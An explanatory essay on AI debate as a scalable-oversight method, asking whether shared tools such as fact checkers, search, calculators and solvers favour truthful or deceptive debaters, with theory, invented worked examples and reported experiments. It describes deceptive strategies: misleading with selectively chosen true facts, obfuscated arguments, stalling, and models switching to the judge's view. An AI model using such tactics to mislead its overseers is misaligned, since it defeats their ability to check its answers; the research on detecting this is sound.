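# Do Shared Analysis Tools Favour Truthful or Deceptive Debaters?

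## What a debate with shared tools is, and how advantage is measured

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems that know more than their supervisors. Ordinary human ratings are unreliable for training such systems, because a rater who cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one will reward plausibility.

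Researchers have given debaters, or proposed giving them, programs that check quotations, search the web, do arithmetic, run code, solve logic puzzles or read the internal workings of another model. A shared tool is a program that both debaters may use on equal terms. It is an open question whether shared tools give more help to the debater defending the truth or the one defending a falsehood.

### The game and its baseline

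In a debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains only what the other loses. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, which would cover beaches, prices, the season and much else. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes the hope that a dispute too large to show a person will narrow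 in this way to a claim simple enough to judge directly.

The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose any lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test in each setting. They also require that when a debater shows the judge part of something the judge cannot see whole, such as a website or a huge image, that part must be genuine. Nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays covered. This condition matters for shared tools because many of them reveal evidence that would otherwise stay hidden.

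In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Most later experiments assign the answers, with the truthful debater defending the correct one and the deceptive debater defending an incorrect one. "Deceptive" here describes the assignment, not the debater's motive.

To test whether having an opponent matters, experimenters compare debate with a setup that has no opponent. The usual choice is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions. They meant it to represent the worst case of training on human ratings, where one system talks to one person who cannot check what it says. Human judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. They were right 84% of the time after debates between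 people who had read the story, and 74% of the time after consultancies.

Debate has not helped every kind of judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technical topics. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with consultancy. Weaker AI judges mostly did not improve by a comparable amount, and in some settings they became less accurate.

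### What each tool settles

The choice between Alaska and Bali is partly a matter of taste, but most of the disputes it raises are about facts, and different tools settle different disputes.

A quotation checker settles the least. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters marked their quotations from a story, and a program compared each one with the text. It labelled exact matches "verified" and everything else "unverified", and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. A match proves only that the words are on the page, not that they mean what the debater says. For example, Bob could accurately quote "two weeks" from a passport office's website where the full sentence reads "at least two weeks, and longer in summer".

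Search, or a file of reference documents, goes further and settles what a source says. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes debates in which the AI debaters received relevant sources and had to cite them while arguing over disputed factual claims. A cited source may still be wrong, or a better one may contradict it.

A calculator can check whether a sum is correct, but not whether it was the right sum to do. For example, Bob's total for the Bali trip can be correct to the cent and still leave out the hotel. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge. They asked for wrong answers built on conceptual mistakes, because arithmetic errors would no longer be believable. Code execution has a similar limit, since it shows only that a program runs and what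 it returns for the inputs somebody chose to try.

A solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Given the traveller's dates, budget and passport delay, it could report whether any itinerary satisfies them all. Problems like this, where an answer may be hard to find but is quick to check, belong to a class called NP. The judge can check an itinerary against a calendar, but has no comparably short evidence to check if the solver reports that none exists. Either result is about the formula, and whoever wrote the formula chose which constraints to include.

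Model-inspection tools are used to examine what a system represents internally while it argues. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes a debate in which each debater can examine the other's internals and win by showing the judge evidence of deception. He doubts that debaters would easily learn to do this, because training examples of catching a deceptive model seem to require deceptive models. Irving and colleagues had suggested a simpler variant, in which each debater sees the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They said this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". The difference between discovering a lie and refuting it matters for every tool on the list, because Alice may know for certain that Bob is lying about the passport but have no evidence to show the judge.

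### Who holds the tool

Some debates have no tools. According to the judge's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), nobody has code execution, search or a calculator. Debates that do have tools can allocate them in three ways.

When only the debaters have the tools, the judge learns only what they choose to report. In Hubinger's proposal, for example, the judge sees what the inspecting debater finds only if that debater presents it. Bob can therefore leave out a search whose results he did not like.

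A system can instead give the tool only to the judge, who then chooses what to check. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) describes an AI judge of coding answers that can look up technical claims, such as how a standard library function behaves, before it gives a score. That system has no debaters, and a tool that only the judge holds is not a shared tool in the sense used here, but the system does show how much checking helps a judge.

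In the third arrangement, everyone has access to the tool, meaning that everyone sees its results. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used a passage checker much like the quotation checker of Khan and colleagues and showed its labels to both the debaters and the judge. The judge could not open the article to read the paragraph before the quotation.

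Debaters with equal access to a tool may not benefit equally, because the tool helps most when it supplies something the user lacked. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using AI judges that had to pick the better of two answers. On long factual answers, a web-based fact checker raised agreement with the known correct choice from 63% to 81% for a judge with a very simple prompt, but only from 78% to 80% for a judge built on the same model with a more careful prompt. On hard programming problems, running the code raised the second judge's agreement from 38%, which is worse than chance, to 72%. On easy ones, where strong judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools reduced agreement by up to 9%, possibly because the added complexity introduced noise.

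The same reasoning applies to two debaters, but they need different things. Suppose Alice is right about the passport, and her only problem is that the judge won't take her word for it. A search engine that finds the official processing times solves that problem. If Bob is wrong, and his problem is that his story lacks convincing detail, the same search engine can give him real agencies, prices and a page about expedited service. Which debater gains more depends on the dispute, even when both have equal access to the tool.

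### Measuring the advantage

The simplest measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. The deceptive debater's win rate is the share on which the judge picks the false answer. When a truthful and a deceptive debater argue over two answers, the two figures add up to 100%. In consultancy they need not, because accuracy averages over sessions with a truthful adviser and sessions with a deceptive one, while the deceiver's win rate depends only on the sessions with a deceptive adviser.

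Neither figure states directly how much better an agent does by defending the truth, which is the truth advantage. Khan and colleagues estimated it with chess-style Elo ratings, subtracting the rating a model earned on incorrect answers from the rating it earned on correct ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a measure that also works without an opponent, the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

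Here p(true) is the judge's belief in the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p(false) is the judge's belief in the false answer after the agent has argued for that one. In their example, p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6. The natural logarithms are about −0.22 and −0.51, so the ASD is about 0.29. An ASD of zero would mean that the agent is equally persuasive when arguing for either answer, and a negative value would mean that it is more persuasive when arguing for the false one.

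The 0.8 and the 0.6 add up to more than one because they come from two separate sessions, one in which the agent argued for the truth and one in which it argued for the falsehood. The judge reads the same transcript either way only in a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously. In that case, p(false) is 1 − p(true), and ASD carries the same information as the judge's score. A belief of 0.8 in the truth would then give log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

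Judge accuracy can mislead when agents happen to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks any answer it likes and the judge believes it completely. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate without checking any answers. The ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the agent would get the same score if it lied.

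Kenton and colleagues observed something close to this in experimental sessions where a lone adviser argued for the answer it would itself have chosen. The adviser chose correctly on 88% of questions with a source article, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. The judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong, so their accuracy was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid plain accuracy for a related reason, since it rewards a judge who defaults to one verdict.

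One weakness of ASD is that it relies on current models to lie convincingly when told to. Another is that it is an average, so a good score can mask a rare but disastrous lie. ASD also depends on the scoring rule. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues explain the measure with logarithms but compute their results with Brier scores, which use squared errors and so avoid the infinite values that logarithms give when a belief reaches zero. Their Brier version simplifies to twice the difference between p(true) and p(false).

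The following numbers are invented. They describe a single adviser who argues for the true answer in one session and the false answer in another, first without a tool and then with one of three tools.

| | p(true) | p(false) | ASD, logarithms | ASD, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Tool A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Tool B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Tool C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

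All three tools make the adviser more convincing, whether the adviser is telling the truth or lying. Tool A multiplies each belief by 1.5, which leaves the logarithmic truth advantage unchanged. Tool B adds 0.20 to each belief, which leaves the Brier truth advantage unchanged but shrinks the logarithmic one. Tool C shrinks both because it helps the lie more than the truth. An experimenter who saw only that truthful advisers had become more persuasive would have called all three tools a success. But a judge who picks whichever answer has a probability above one half would have been right in both sessions without a tool. With any of the three tools, that judge would side with the adviser in both sessions, whether or not the adviser was right.

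In a simultaneous debate, the judge's two beliefs must add up to one, so they cannot both rise. If a tool helps both sides equally, the gains cancel and the judge's beliefs are the same as they would have been without it.

There are three views of how shared tools affect the truth advantage. The first is that they favour the truthful debater, because an easy and reliable check can expose a false claim without hurting an honest one. The second is that a deceptive debater can use them just as well by picking results that are accurate but misleading. This danger remains even in the setting of *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), where debaters reveal only true facts but the judge will consider only a limited number of them. The third is that the effect depends on the judge's own checking. Elasky and colleagues' findings suggest this, since an AI critic helped only when it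 could both tell right answers from wrong better than the judge could and have its claims verified by the judge rather than taken on trust.

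## The view that shared tools favour the truthful debater

People who expect shared tools to favour the truthful debater usually argue that this debater has an advantage even without them. A true answer can be correct throughout, but a false one must contain an error somewhere once its defender has to explain it, and the opponent only has to find that error. A tool that checks facts makes the error easier to find and harder to deny. Another version of the argument grants that a deceiver can get something useful out of almost any tool, but holds that doing so takes more effort.

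### One flaw is enough

Irving and colleagues wrote this asymmetry into the rules of their game. A debater wins by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many others the opponent has given. If Bob gives five reasons for choosing Bali, Alice can ignore four of them and challenge him on the passport. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues' rule keeps debates short and makes extra arguments risky for a liar.

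The rule doesn't suit every kind of argument, because a good case sometimes consists of many weak pieces of evidence, each open to attack. For those cases, Irving and colleagues would have debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They also worry that human judges will find the rule unnatural. A judge who liked Bob's most moving argument may still believe it after Alice has shown that a less moving one was misleading.

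A flaw in a long argument might still be hidden among a million steps, too many to show a judge. The debaters can find it by repeatedly cutting the argument in half. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, which also works on a small scale. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are actually six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Bob asks her to split her total between the two halves of the range. She correctly puts four in 1–8, which leaves her claiming three in 9–16, where there are only two. Bob picks that half. Alice now claims two in 9–12 and one in 13–16, and Bob picks 9–12, which contains only 11. She claims one in 9–10 and one in 11–12, and Bob picks 9–10. Alice has to name the prime. She says 9, and the judge, who so far has only checked that her figures add up, sees that 9 is three times three.

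Splitting her totals differently would not have helped Alice. If two numbers add up to a false total, at least one of them is false, so any split would have left a false total for a smaller range. If she had told the truth from the start, the last check would have confirmed her claim whichever halves Bob picked.

Sixteen numbers take four rounds, and 1,048,576 take 20. The method also works for a computation of about a million steps. Alice gives its state at the end and at the halfway point, Bob picks the half he disputes, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. Doubling the length of the computation adds one round. The computation has to be deterministic, because two honest runs of a random process would differ.

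Irving and colleagues make the general point with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can check a short argument about a question q. With one adviser, and then with an opponent who gets a single reply, the judge can settle questions of these forms:

One adviser: there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts.

Two debaters: there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

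The one-adviser form covers NP problems, such as finding a workable itinerary. If the debaters keep alternating for a number of turns that grows moderately with the size of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The added power comes from the words "for every y", which mean that Alice's case has to survive the best reply anyone could make. Bob's job is to find that reply. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly.

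In this procedure, a shared tool can help Bob find the false half and can also do the final check. Irving and colleagues tried a very simple shared tool in an informal game between people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge did not, and each debater could reveal only one genuine pixel. Lying was extremely difficult. Alice can say that a certain pixel is green without revealing it. If Bob knows that this is false, he can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he concedes that she is right. The option to reveal one pixel therefore acts as a check on claims about every pixel, even if nobody uses it.

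They also ran a version in which AI debaters argued over the identity of handwritten digits and an image classifier was the judge. The classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When a truthful and a deceptive debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the truthful one won on 88.9% of the images, even though the deceptive one could pick whichever wrong digit was easiest to defend. The deceptive debater had to name that digit at the start. When it could instead change its answer as pixels were revealed, the truthful debater won 74.4% of the time.

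### A debate in which everyone consults the same oracle

The 2018 proof assumes that both debaters can compute anything. In practice, a lie will win if refuting it takes a thousand years of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops this assumption for the truthful debater but keeps it for the liar.

In their model, both debaters and the judge can consult an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. The oracle mainly stands for human judgement, but they also mention search results, sensor readings and the output of other software. The debate is about what a fixed set of instructions would produce if somebody followed them for T steps, consulting the oracle as needed. A protocol counts as successful only if the debater defending the correct answer has a strategy that beats every opponent, including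 one with unlimited computing time.

They prove that such a protocol exists for any question that the instructions can settle. When the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the truthful debater wins with certainty. The protocol requires the following resources, where l is the length of a question to the oracle.

| | Work | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful debater | on the order of T log T steps | as many as the instructions require |
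| Deceptive debater | no limit | no limit |
| Judge | on the order of l log T steps | a fixed number, however large T is |

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) describe a protocol in which Alice writes out every step of the computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that step, asks the oracle at most one question, and declares Alice the winner if the step is correct and Bob the winner if it isn't.

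Suppose Alice is lying, so that the instructions really lead to "no" but her transcript ends in "yes". Bob has followed the instructions himself, and he compares his transcript with hers to find the first line where they differ. Everything above that line agrees, so Alice's line must either break the instructions or misreport the oracle. The judge asks the oracle the same question and gets the same answer Bob got. Alice may have spent a billion times as long as Bob deciding where to hide the false line, but Bob will still find it by comparing the transcripts. If Bob is the liar instead, every line of Alice's transcript is correct, so he has no false line to point to.

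The figures in the table also assume cross-examination, here meaning questioning a separate copy of the opponent that cannot adapt its answers to what anyone said later. With cross-examination, the judge may also look up single lines of the transcript without reading the rest. Without cross-examination, the protocol goes back to halving, and the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the computation needs.

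Human raters and search engines do not always give the same answer twice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have another version for an oracle that answers with some probability. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent disputes this estimate, real raters look at the study, and the system wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

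In this version, the number of questions the judge must ask grows with K squared, where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small errors. If every probability in the oracle shifts by some small amount, the probability of the final answer moves by less than K times that amount. K stays small for a stable computation, however long it is, but it can be as large as T for a fragile one, in which case debate doesn't reduce the judge's work.

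A fixed number of questions can still be very large. With K at 1, the published protocol requires the stated probability to be within 1/600 of the measured one, and the judge needs about 20 million samples to check that for a single disputed step. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical system could surely use a rougher check. But the theorem is about how the judge's workload grows, and is a poor guide to its actual size.

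The theorem also defines the true answer as whatever the instructions produce when this oracle answers the questions. If a search engine returns the wrong date, that date counts as correct in the debate, and a liar whose story depends on it will win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

The model suits tools better than human raters in one respect, because debaters can call the same calculator or code runner that the judge will call. When the oracle is a human rater, debaters have to predict what the rater would say, since only the judge's questions reach a real person. However, the model puts no limit on the debaters' own calls, while a real debate may allow only a few.

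### Why the kind of tool should not matter

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted adviser can convince a fast checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. This seems to make the second debater unnecessary, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false once the computation can consult a black box, such as a search engine or a human rater. Shamir's proof rewrites logic as algebra, so that "x and y" becomes x times y, and then tests the result with numbers other than 0 and 1. The black box can't answer a question in which a number like 17 replaces a yes or a no.

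Complexity theorists say that a result relativises if it stays true when everyone involved gets access to the same black box. The debate result relativises because Alice and Bob still take turns and the judge still checks one small thing at the end. The only change is that this check may now involve a call to the tool. The proof works whether the tool is a search engine, a solver or a panel of doctors, provided it gives all three parties the same answers. This is the best theoretical reason to think that a shared tool will not favour the liar merely because the liar can use it too.

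Two debaters are not always necessary, though. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols in which one adviser and a black box are enough, if the black box has a simple algebraic structure or if a small share of wrong answers would not change the result. For example, a few wrong lookups might not change the conclusion of a survey of several hundred studies, but one would ruin a holiday plan that depends on a single passport rule.

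The same paper objects that debate assumes two equally able debaters, one of whom is truthful. The method's proof covers liars with unlimited computing power, but only if they set out their case in steps that the shared oracle can check. A more capable system may know shortcuts that no shared tool can confirm. In an online comment on later debate research, Irving describes the debaters as sharing a set of functions they can call, which in practice means they are the same model or similar ones. He expects a stronger or very different model to find arguments that its opponent cannot defend against. Bob might then know that Alice is wrong but be unable to say where, a failure known as an obfuscated argument.

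### What it costs to make a tool mislead

In many disputes, the judge hears some evidence from each side and weighs it, much as a jury does, with no transcript to check line by line. Economists who study trials have asked when this process favours the side that is right.

The standard starting point is a 1986 article by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts on decision-makers who depend on interested parties for information. As Botelho (2001) summarises it in *Strategic behavior at trial*, competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests leads even a naive decision-maker to the decision that full information would support. Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, illustrates the reasoning behind such results with an example. A party knows that a number between one and ten is three, and wants the judge to think it is high. He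 may be vague but not lie, so he can say "between two and five" but not "between five and eight". If the judge always assumes the lowest number in the range, the party does best to give a range that starts at three, and the judge learns the number.

That judge has to be shrewd enough to treat vagueness as a bad sign. If there is also an opponent who wants the number to look low, the judge can be quite gullible, because the opponent will volunteer that the number is no higher than three.

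Without the rule against lying, the party would say "ten". Sanchirico criticises Milgrom and Roberts for assuming that people obey this rule even when it hurts them. In an AI debate, a quotation checker can enforce part of this rule. Bob can still leave out the sentence that defeats his case, but he cannot invent a better one, and Alice can quote the one he omitted.

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, add the cost of finding evidence. Botelho explains their model as a contest with a coin whose bias represents the truth of the case. Each side pays a constant price per flip, and the plaintiff shows the jury only heads while the defendant shows only tails. The jurors start out biased and naively treat what they see as a random sample, but they still reach the right estimate as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

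A simplified version with an unbiased jury shows why. Let the coin land heads with probability p and let each flip cost c. The jury sees h heads and t tails and estimates p as h/(h + t). The plaintiff's award is S times that estimate. On average a head costs the plaintiff c/p, and a tail costs the defendant c/(1 − p). Each side stops when one more result would cost as much as it is worth:

S × t/(h + t)² = c/p

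S × h/(h + t)² = c/(1 − p)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives h/t = p/(1 − p), which makes the jury's estimate exactly p. Both sides also flip the same number of times. With a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and 100 flips each, the plaintiff shows about 80 heads and the defendant about 20 tails, so the jury sees about 100 results in the right proportion. The plaintiff can show more results without extra money or skill because each of its flips is four times as likely as the defendant's to land the way it needs.

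If the flips are searches or runs of a program, this becomes an argument for shared tools. But it depends on how the judge combines the evidence. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino (2000) made the jury's bias multiply the estimate instead of adding to it, and also let the scale of the arguments affect how the jury saw them. Competition between the parties then failed to remove the bias and could make it worse. The amount of evidence also matters less if the judge hears only the best item from each side. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compare a court that works from the most favourable evidence each party can produce with a neutral investigator who averages a sample, and find that neither is always better.

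A tool's repurposing cost is the extra effort a deceiver needs to get misleading but usable output from a tool built to find truth. Sanchirico shows that to deter deception, a cost of this kind must exceed what the deceiver would gain. In Sanchirico's example, a regulator will fine a firm $130,000 unless it presents a certain kind of evidence that it followed the rules. Producing this evidence costs $20,000 for a firm that complied and $140,000 for one that did not. The honest firm produces the evidence, and the dishonest firm pays the fine because faking the evidence would cost more.

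Now suppose, going beyond Sanchirico's example, that new software lets everyone produce the evidence at a tenth of the cost. The honest firm pays $2,000 and the dishonest one $14,000. Faking is still seven times as expensive, but both firms will now pay for the evidence, so the regulator can no longer tell them apart.

The same thing can happen in a debate when debaters can use tools many times. In the following model, which uses invented numbers, each use of a tool gives the truthful debater usable support with probability 0.5 and the deceiver with probability 0.1. If each use succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the last column, the truthful debater can use the same tool to discredit four out of five of the supporting results the deceiver finds, and the deceiver can foresee which ones will survive, so the deceiver's chance per use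 drops to 0.02.

| Uses | Truthful debater | Deceiver | Deceiver, facing rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 10% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 96% | 45% |
| 150 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95% |

The truthful debater needs two tool uses on average and the deceiver needs ten, so repurposing the tools takes eight extra uses however many are allowed. The limit determines whether the deceiver has enough uses to do this. Without rebuttal, the gap between the debaters is widest at three uses, at about 60 percentage points, and falls to four points by 30 uses. With rebuttal, the gap at 30 uses is about 55 points, but a deceiver with 150 uses can search until it finds something that survives rebuttal.

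The deceiver's success depends heavily on foresight. If it cannot predict the rebuttals, it has to pick one of its finds blindly, and that pick has a one-in-five chance of surviving, so it can succeed at most 20% of the time. Presenting all its finds at once would be even worse if one exposed flaw loses the debate. The model is crude in other ways too, since it treats every use as independent and assumes the judge accepts anything that survives.

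The possibility of rebuttal can also deter lies. Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, observes that people underrate cross-examination because it rarely destroys a witness's credibility in court. This is rare because lawyers do not call the witnesses whose credibility it would destroy. The unspent pixel in the cat-and-dog game has the same deterrent effect. Judging a shared checking tool by the number of lies it exposed in transcripts would therefore miss the lies that debaters never tried.

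Even so, both sides will often present evidence. *Dueling Experts: Evidence Production and Imperfect Verification* models experts who present good evidence when their side has it and fabricate evidence when it doesn't. The judge always receives the good evidence when it exists, but sometimes mistakes it for fabricated evidence.

### Whether debaters argue better for what they believe

The truthful side might have an advantage even without tools, if AI systems are less persuasive when they argue for things they do not believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They collected 300 questions of opinion, most of them moral dilemmas, and asked each model for its view five times. They then reworded the questions and kept only the 145 on which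 every model was consistent. Every pair of models debated, arguing both sides, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four models earned higher Elo ratings when they argued for the side they had endorsed. They also did better in consultancy, where a model argues alone, when they agreed with what they were saying.

Other results from the same experiment are less encouraging. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that a model had made for and against its own view, without knowing which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant, and those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. When the models could choose a side and were told that the judge leaned the other way, they often abandoned their own view and argued for the judge's. In debates where one side could read the other's statement before answering it, the judge favoured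 the second speaker in five of the six pairings.

The judge's prior beliefs may also explain the main result. The judge tended to choose the same side of a question regardless of who defended it, with an average agreement of 84.5% across repeated simultaneous debates. AI models often share opinions, so this judge may have agreed with the debaters on most questions. If it did, a debater arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's belief too, and would have won more often without being more persuasive. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, but they did not measure them.

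The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment measures the effect of belief rather than the truth advantage. A deceptive debater that sincerely believes its wrong answer would get any benefit that conviction brings, while a truthful debater that doubts its correct answer would not. The models also used more evidence when arguing against their own beliefs. Because search tools provide evidence, this finding gives some reason to doubt that they will favour the truth.

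## The view that a deceiver can use the same tools as well

A fact-checking tool checks one claim at a time. It can stop a debater from inventing facts, but the debater still chooses which facts to mention, and a careful choice of true statements can support a false conclusion. A better tool does nothing to stop this kind of deception, and it may even help the deceiver, because a "verified" label can make a misleading fact look like a fair summary.

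### Four true facts and a fifth

Suppose the question is whether the Harbour restaurant gave twelve tourists food poisoning. It didn't, but Bob has to argue that it did. He presents four facts:

1. All twelve tourists saw a doctor about food poisoning on Saturday.
2. All twelve had eaten dinner at the Harbour on Friday.
3. In March, an inspector had reported the restaurant for a broken fridge.
4. On Saturday morning, the staff threw away all their fish.

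A search tool confirms each of Bob's four facts. Alice then adds that the tourists' stomach cramps began on Friday afternoon, on the coach that brought them to town. Bob's facts are still true, but the dinner can't have caused an illness that started before it.

Alice's ability to add the fifth fact is enough here because she knows about the coach, has a turn left to mention it, and can use the search tool to find the doctor's notes, so the judge doesn't have to take her word for it. The judge also needs no medical training to see why the timing matters. If any one of these conditions failed, Bob could win. For example, if the notes are confidential, the tool will verify all four of his facts and find nothing to support hers. A tool with patchy coverage can favour the wrong side even when both debaters have equal access to it and neither lies.

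The judge can also go wrong without any gap in coverage. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (2026) describes an experiment in which some AI judges had an oracle confirm a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then wrongly decided that this debater had the better case. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) led AI models from 14 families to false conclusions using only true fragments, though no opponent in their setting was assigned to supply what was missing.

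### A debate in which nobody can lie

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey studied selection mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* Their model, feature debate, assumes that fact-checking works. It represents the world as an endless list of features, each a number from 0 to 1, and both debaters can see all of them. The debaters are asked for a quantity f that depends on the features, and each gives an answer between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing one feature each per round for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N features. The judge can check one feature per debate. Since an opponent could point out any lie and the judge could then punish it, Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters reveal only true values.

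At the end, the judge works out the expected value of f from the features on view. If this final belief is b and the two answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater scores

|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and the second scores the negative of that. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's belief therefore wins. The judge knows how likely every possible world was beforehand and updates correctly on each feature, but treats the features as if they had turned up by chance, ignoring the fact that the debaters picked them.

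An honest debater wins in this model whenever f depends on no more than N features, because they have enough turns to reveal everything relevant, whatever the opponent does. But the guarantee can fail completely if the relevant features outnumber the rounds by even one.

Debate can fail because the truth may take more facts to establish than the falsehood. Suppose an aircraft is fit to fly only if all 13 of its systems work, and the judge initially thinks each system is as likely to work as not. All 13 do work, and the debate has ten rounds. Alice shows that ten of the systems work, while Bob brings up only irrelevant facts. The judge is still unsure about three systems, so it thinks the chance that the aircraft is fit to fly is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. Debaters score by matching the judge's final belief, so both do best to answer "1/8" at the start, even though they know the right answer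 is 1. In Kovařík and Carey's own worst case, features can take any value from 0 to 1, and the answer is yes only if N + 1 of them are exactly 1. The judge believes the answer is no until it sees the last of these features, so a debate of N rounds, which is one round too short, produces the largest possible error.

This failure depends on the judge being naive. If one of the aircraft's systems had been broken, Bob would have revealed it and won at once. A judge who wondered why Bob was talking about seats could conclude that he had found nothing better. The same inference makes the unused pixel count as evidence in Irving and colleagues' cat-and-dog game. But the judge has to be confident that Bob would have found a broken system if there had been one.

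Silence isn't always informative. If the question is whether an odd number of systems work, the judge stays at 1/2 until the last system is revealed, and learns nothing from Bob's choice of topic. If the judge instead expects working systems to be rare, the judge confidently assumes there are no more, then changes sides when a debater reveals another, which gives the last speaker a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest testing a debate by running it again with the speaking order reversed. In their model, if the reversal moves the judge's final belief from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst-case error is at least half the difference, or 0.2.

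A deceiver can also stall. Suppose Alice is recommending a hotel and Bob reveals, truthfully, that it is on a list of condemned buildings. Alice has to spend a turn revealing that the owners have since rebuilt it. The judge's belief goes back to where it was, but Alice has one turn fewer for her main case. Bob has also used a turn, but he had no better use for it. Alice loses more turns if each objection takes several facts to answer. If each takes three, she can answer only three objections in ten rounds, with one turn left for everything else. A shared fact checker would confirm Bob's objections as readily as Alice's replies, since both are true.

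Truthful debaters do better when each fact is a separate piece of evidence that shifts the odds by a fixed factor. Both debaters then present their strongest facts, and it makes no difference who speaks first. Any error comes from facts they had no time to present. For example, Alice, who is right, might have ten facts that each double the odds in her favour, while Bob has two that each divide them by eight. If the odds start even, all twelve facts together would make them 16 to 1 for Alice.

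| Rounds | Effect of Alice's facts | Effect of Bob's facts | Odds for the right answer | Judge's belief in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 4 | ÷ 64 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 6 | × 64 | ÷ 64 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | × 1,024 | ÷ 64 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Bob has two strong facts and wants a short debate. Froeb and Kobayashi's naive jury reached the right estimate because each side could keep gathering evidence for as long as it was worthwhile, whereas here the judge loses patience before that point. If the debaters present their strongest facts first, the judge can at least tell that it is safe to stop once the losing side could not catch up even if all its remaining facts were as strong as its last one.

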